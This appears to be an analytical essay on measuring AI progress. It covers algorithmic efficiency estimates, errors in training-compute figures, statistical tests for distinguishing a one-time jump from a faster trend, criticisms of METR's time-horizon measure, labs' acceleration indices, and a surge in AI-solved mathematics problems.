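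| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's language study, with updated data | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× |
| Scher | 20× | 2–200× |
| Overall guess in Epoch AI's review | 10× | 2–50× |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others 95%. The Rosetta Stone study's factor of 6 falls in the middle. As a check, Ho and colleagues also measured how much ability rises when compute stays fixed. They found a median gain of about 0.4 units a year, a little above the 0.3 from their main method, but individual comparisons ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

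Some of the spread comes from comparing models in pairs. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. That figure is not credible, but the averages include pairs that give less extreme results.

Curve fitting avoids this problem, but it assumes that every company has equally good methods on any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, or the worst, the fit wrongly attributes the effect of those methods to compute. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the rate the 2024 language study found.

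Developers can also save money by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and needed 3% of the training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's training sees a gain of more than thirtyfold but leaves out the spending on the large model. Distillation therefore makes matching an earlier result look much cheaper than achieving it first.

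Falling prices also can't be used as a measure of algorithmic progress. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. For models with downloadable weights on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the decline that remained after adjusting for hardware was a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

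### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement in methods saves the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training language models of several sizes with old and new methods. They compared the LSTM, a design that was common before 2017, with a modern version of the Transformer, the design that replaced it. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ operations makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient.

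The two measured points imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the advantage would grow about 1.8-fold a year even if nobody invented anything after the Transformer, and a study that looked only at dates would count this growth as new algorithmic progress.

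They attribute most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes of this kind, the switch to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against training data. The other innovations they examined contributed little. The main weakness is the extrapolation to 10²³ operations, at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Their largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Their estimate of the gains from better data comes from other research.

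Better data is the main rival explanation. Epoch AI's review notes that GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later methods nearly a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough for that. Companies now spend billions of dollars on selecting, writing and generating training data, which could explain much of the gap. Improvements in data also fit recent experience better than gains that appear only at larger scale, because abilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

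If gains depend on scale, there is more than one right answer to how much more efficient new methods are. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient at that scale. The company could instead use the new methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the smaller scale.

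Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. Over a decade, it could be very large. A single yearly multiplier is therefore tolerable for comparing two models of similar size and date, but unsafe for converting the training compute of AlexNet or AlphaGo Zero to a 2026 equivalent, because the answer would depend mostly on the scale at which the multiplier was estimated.

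### Missing and mistaken compute figures

Adjusting for compute also requires knowing how much the new system used, and often only the company knows. Epoch AI's database has no training compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. The models analysts most want to judge are therefore the most likely to be left out or to have their compute guessed.

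Public estimates of training compute can be badly off. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Willison (2025) posted a writer's note reporting Anthropic's correction that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

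Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who tracks AI hardware, had guessed from prices and chip speeds that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he concluded from Kaplan's figures that several of them had probably used less than 10²⁶, which would make his guess more than three times too high. He could reconcile the lower figure with the prices by assuming that the chips ran less efficiently and that Anthropic used a more precise number format. Because several combinations of assumptions fit the same prices, prices alone can't show how much compute the training used.

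A threefold error in estimating training compute can reverse the verdict on whether a result came ahead of schedule. Suppose a new model appears one year after an older one and reaches an ability that the older methods would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match. Efficiency normally triples each year.

| Compute the new model used | Gain in efficiency | Years of usual progress | Verdict on its methods |
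|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ (outside estimate) | 1.7× | 0.5 | Half a year behind |
| 1 × 10²⁶ (true figure) | 5× | 1.5 | Half a year ahead |

Efficiency triples each year in this example, so an error of a factor of three changes the verdict by exactly a year. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the same error would change it by about half a year. The true figures for Claude could also be well below Kaplan's limit, which would make the error larger.

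Efficiency gains are ratios, so if every compute estimate in a series were three times too high, the error would cancel. Uneven errors do distort the results. If outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute but estimate OpenAI's correctly, Anthropic's methods will look worse than they are. If the overestimates began only recently, algorithmic progress will seem to have slowed.

Adjustments for compute can also miss the later stages of training. Language models are first pretrained to predict text, then improved on tasks such as coding through reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. An analyst who adjusted only for pretraining compute would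 credit the whole rise to better methods, though some of it may have come from extra compute in the later stage.

### When to adjust

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in abilities in recent years. His judgement about Claude deserves more weight than outsiders' because Anthropic knows how much compute it has used and they don't. Money may still matter, however. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

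A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do next year should use the unadjusted trend, as should a forecast of the match with Lee Sedol made beforehand. A forecast that removed the growth in spending would apply only if companies stopped raising their budgets.

The three factors still matter for such a forecast when one of them is about to change. At 12.6-fold growth a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 2.7 years. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors continued, the same growth would take 4.8 years. Spending shows no sign of levelling off yet. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. These totals cover everything the companies do, including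 serving customers, so they are a poor guide to the cost of any one training run.

Someone who wants to know whether researchers have found better ideas needs the adjusted trend, with ranges for both the compute estimate and the yearly gain in efficiency. When a company publishes neither the compute nor the methods behind a recent model, the resulting range will often be too wide for outsiders to tell whether the model is ahead of the trend or behind it.

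Even a perfect adjustment for training compute would not remove the effect of spending on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. With the same researchers and four times the compute for experiments, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but they allow a rough estimate of the size of the problem Brundage raised in 2015, that gains from running more experiments are later counted as algorithmic progress.

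## Telling a single jump from a faster trend

An unusually large budget can put one system ahead of the trend, and the trend then catches up. If the pace of research has risen, each later system will be further ahead of the old trend than the one before. The first surprising result looks the same in both cases, but the two cases lead to very different forecasts.

Suppose an index of ability has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new best model comes out every three months. The January 2026 model scores 100, exactly on trend. The April model should score 102.5 but scores 105. A one-time gain of 2.5 points would explain the April score exactly, and so would a doubling of the pace to 20 points a year since January.

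| Date | Single jump | Doubled pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 107.5 | 110 | 2.5 |
| October 2026 | 110 | 115 | 5 |
| January 2027 | 112.5 | 120 | 7.5 |
| January 2028 | 122.5 | 140 | 17.5 |

The index reaches 130 in October 2028 after a single jump, or in July 2027 at the doubled pace. The April score could also be a measurement error, in which case the July model should score 105, back on the old line.

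### Fitting a line with a break

One equation covers both readings:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *J* × [*t* ≥ *s*] + *d* × max(0, *t* − *s*)

Here *s* is the date of the break. The square bracket equals 1 from that date on and 0 before it, so *J* is the size of the jump. The last term is zero before the break and grows by *d* a year afterwards, so *d* is the change in slope. The line only jumps if *d* = 0 and only bends if *J* = 0. Least squares finds the other values for any given *s*. A computer repeats the fit for every candidate date and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

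Extra terms always reduce the errors, even on data with no break. If the analyst fixes the date beforehand, a standard test can allow for this and will raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. Picking the best of many dates raises that rate, for the same reason that watching many benchmarks produces false alarms. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, which limits the increase, but the real rate can still be far above 5%. To correct for the search, the analyst can generate many artificial series from a single straight line with realistic noise, run the whole search on each, and count how often the best break looks as convincing as the one in the real data. Ho and colleagues used simulations like these to get their false-alarm rate of 38%.

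Breaks near the end of a series need care because a jump placed just before the last point matches that point exactly, whatever its value. The good fit is therefore not evidence that a jump occurred.

Later points settle the question once they fix the new slope. If *n* scores come *h* years apart and each has an error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope through them is

σ√(12 / (*n*³ − *n*)) / *h*

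Suppose σ is 2 points in the example above. With three scores from April onwards, the standard error of the slope is 5.7 points a year, too large to establish a change of 10 points a year. With four scores it is 3.6, so the change is 2.8 standard errors, which is usually enough. We could therefore tell a jump from a faster trend in January 2027, with the third model after the surprising one. If σ were 4 points, we would need seven scores to reach the same confidence, and would have to wait until October 2027. These figures assume we know the old slope exactly, so in practice the wait is longer.

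A real bend can also appear when no individual company has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from company revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. A record series can bend in the same way if one company improves faster than the rest and overtakes them. The record follows the slower line until then and the faster line afterwards.

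### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of recent years comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

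The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

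Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Rosetta Stone scale, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can do tasks of only about 70 minutes with 80% reliability.

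A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks:

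| Period of the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.

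Some of the faster growth since 2023 comes from changing the tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even so, the whole interval for the doubling time since 2023 lies below 196 days, which is fair evidence that growth sped up.

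The date and size of the bend are less clear. Epoch AI finds that METR's horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024, while Epoch's own index sped up by 90% in April 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. That looks more like a trend that steepened gradually than one that broke on a single date.

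### The models above the line

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Extending a line from it shows how far later models were ahead:

| Model and release | 50% horizon | Ahead at a 196-day doubling | Ahead at a 131-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.8 months | 2.7 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 6.4 months | 2.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 6.6 months | 1.4 months |
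| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 11.7 months | 4.1 months |

All four models were above the seven-month trend line. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were ahead of it by almost the same amount, about one doubling, so at the end of 2025 a single jump early in the year explained the results quite well. If there had been only that jump, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 6.8 hours. METR measured 12 hours, which fits a steeper trend line better.

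But the measurement is too imprecise to rule out the jump. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or almost 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. Within weeks, a model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, half the central forecast. Cotra did not take that estimate literally, but concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

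The next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, did not settle the matter. METR added it in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. The article gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original graph, but METR's first figure was seven months. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for the period since 2023.

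Any forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

### Criticisms of the measure

Many of the criticisms concern the level of the horizons. METR (2026) discussed several of them in March, after correcting a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table above predate the correction. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set had measured human times. The rest were estimates, and METR calculates that one in five estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four.

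The fit also behaves oddly when a strong model fails an easy task. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

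A few tasks can affect the estimate just as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving those out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the 6.8 hours that the single-jump reading predicts. Most of the drop comes from excluding four research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the four.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale but leaves its slope unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder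 tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short compared with the others and the measured slope wrong.

William Fithian's objection, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), concerns the slope of the trend. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

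This could create a false acceleration while models pass through the flat stretch. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so much of the climb to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes was within that stretch. But the horizon doubled about every 174 days during that climb and about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, after the flat stretch. Progress was slower where it should have been easiest, so correcting for Fithian's finding would make the acceleration in 2025 larger.

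Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the horizons do not describe real work. Naam used Epoch AI's index to extend METR's measure to newer models, then compared the result with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the extended trend gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's.

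METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas real jobs depend on context and other people's judgement. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. The November update covered more messy work, in which models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

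A constant gap between tests and real work would affect the level but not the trend. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extended trend predicts. A growing gap would be a serious problem for forecasts of real work. However, the comparison covers only four months and uses horizons inferred from another index, since METR's own tasks could not measure models that strong. The 80% figure is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If missing files or permissions make more than a fifth of a company's tasks at every length impossible, no model will have an 80% horizon, however able it is.

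METR has also defended its use of an exponential curve, which fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It sees no slowdown that would justify an S-curve, which levels off. But the comparison ended just before the models that matter most to the dispute over whether the trend has bent.

### How laboratories use the slope

Anthropic uses a similar comparison to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, Anthropic introduced an index of this kind in its safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. The index follows the Rosetta Stone method but adds Anthropic's internal tests to public ones. Analysts fit one line to the models before a chosen date and another to later models, then divide the second slope by the first.

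The ratio has risen as new models have come out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Opus 5.5 (the company's report on the model's abilities and risks), about 1.7 from a later card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 with unreleased models included. In November, METR published its own assessment, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR concluded that abilities had grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

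The public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no change in slope. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models rule this out, because they continue to climb along the steeper line. They serve the same purpose as the later points in the invented example, and outsiders would have had to wait months to see them.

A jump and a bend can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. So a slope ratio of 1.9 may include some of the jump. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out one obvious cause of a steeper slope but not a jump from a single large model.

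dprkay also cautions that the error bars are very large, and that an index built from tests may tend towards straight lines because people write new tests in response to the latest models. Some of the researchers METR interviewed thought hiring was a main cause, and a slope doesn't show how much is due to more staff and how much to better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which means outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

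The ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thinks the company has probably crossed it already. An interval of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle whether it has, and the index measures acceleration from all causes, while the threshold concerns only AI's contribution. The comparison is still better evidence than Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey that METR (2026) judged to have too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

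OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits on pretraining loss instead. Companies would agree on levels of loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In his reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss makes a poor limit by itself. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains in its summary of the exchange. A company could also change its measured loss by changing its training data or test format. A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

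Some of the largest gains also don't appear in loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A test for faster growth that used only loss would therefore have detected no change when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic plans to track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and AI's effect on research speed together. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

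### When the fit hardly matters

Some changes are so large that they are clear whichever curve or date one chooses. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four.

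If problems fall independently at a steady average rate, the number resolved in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ per period, the chance of *k* or more is

P(*k* or more) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^*i* / *i*!, summed over *i* = *k*, *k* + 1, *k* + 2 and so on

Mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year on average from 1992 to 2025. Even if the record of four a year were the normal rate, we would expect two in six months (λ = 2), and the Poisson probability of 32 or more would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. For that probability to reach even 5%, mathematicians would have to resolve about 47 a year, nearly 12 times the record.

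The independence assumption is wrong, because one new model can resolve many problems at once. Suppose the 32 problems were resolved in four bursts of eight, and past problems were also resolved in bursts of eight. The old average of two problems in six months is then a quarter of a burst, and the chance of four or more bursts is about one in 7,500. That is far more likely than 2 × 10⁻²⁷, but it still rules out the old rate for practical purposes. There is also no evidence that people used to resolve famous problems eight at a time.

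Even if djbinder had picked the most striking of 400 possible six-month windows, the chance would rise only to about 10⁻²⁴.

The ranking could bias the comparison. A count of mentions favours problems that are popular now, so it may leave out some that people solved in the 1990s and then stopped writing about, which would make the old rate too low. A famous solution also attracts new papers, which could lift recently solved problems into the top 100 if the count includes those papers. But to explain the result, these biases would have to have left out dozens of earlier solutions or added dozens of recent ones. If only 16 of the 32 belonged on the list, the chance of seeing that many at the record rate would still be about one in two billion. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the AI results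 weren't mostly easy counterexamples either.

We can't tell from the count how much of the change came from better methods and how much from compute. OpenAI put the cost of finding solutions to ten problems in August at roughly $2,000 in total, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. For the company's October release, which reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each success cost $1,100 to $11,000. These sums are small for research, so heavy spending on individual problems probably doesn't explain the change. But OpenAI has not disclosed the compute used to train the model, so nobody outside the company can make the adjustment that Brundage asked for with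 AlphaGo.

We also can't tell from the count whether mathematics has had one jump or entered a faster trend. Each problem is a threshold, like a first win over a Go professional, so steady improvement could have brought many solutions at once. If models keep resolving problems at the same proportional rate, they will resolve about 22 of the remaining 68 in the next six months, but they will resolve far fewer if they have mostly cleared a backlog of problems that were already within their reach.
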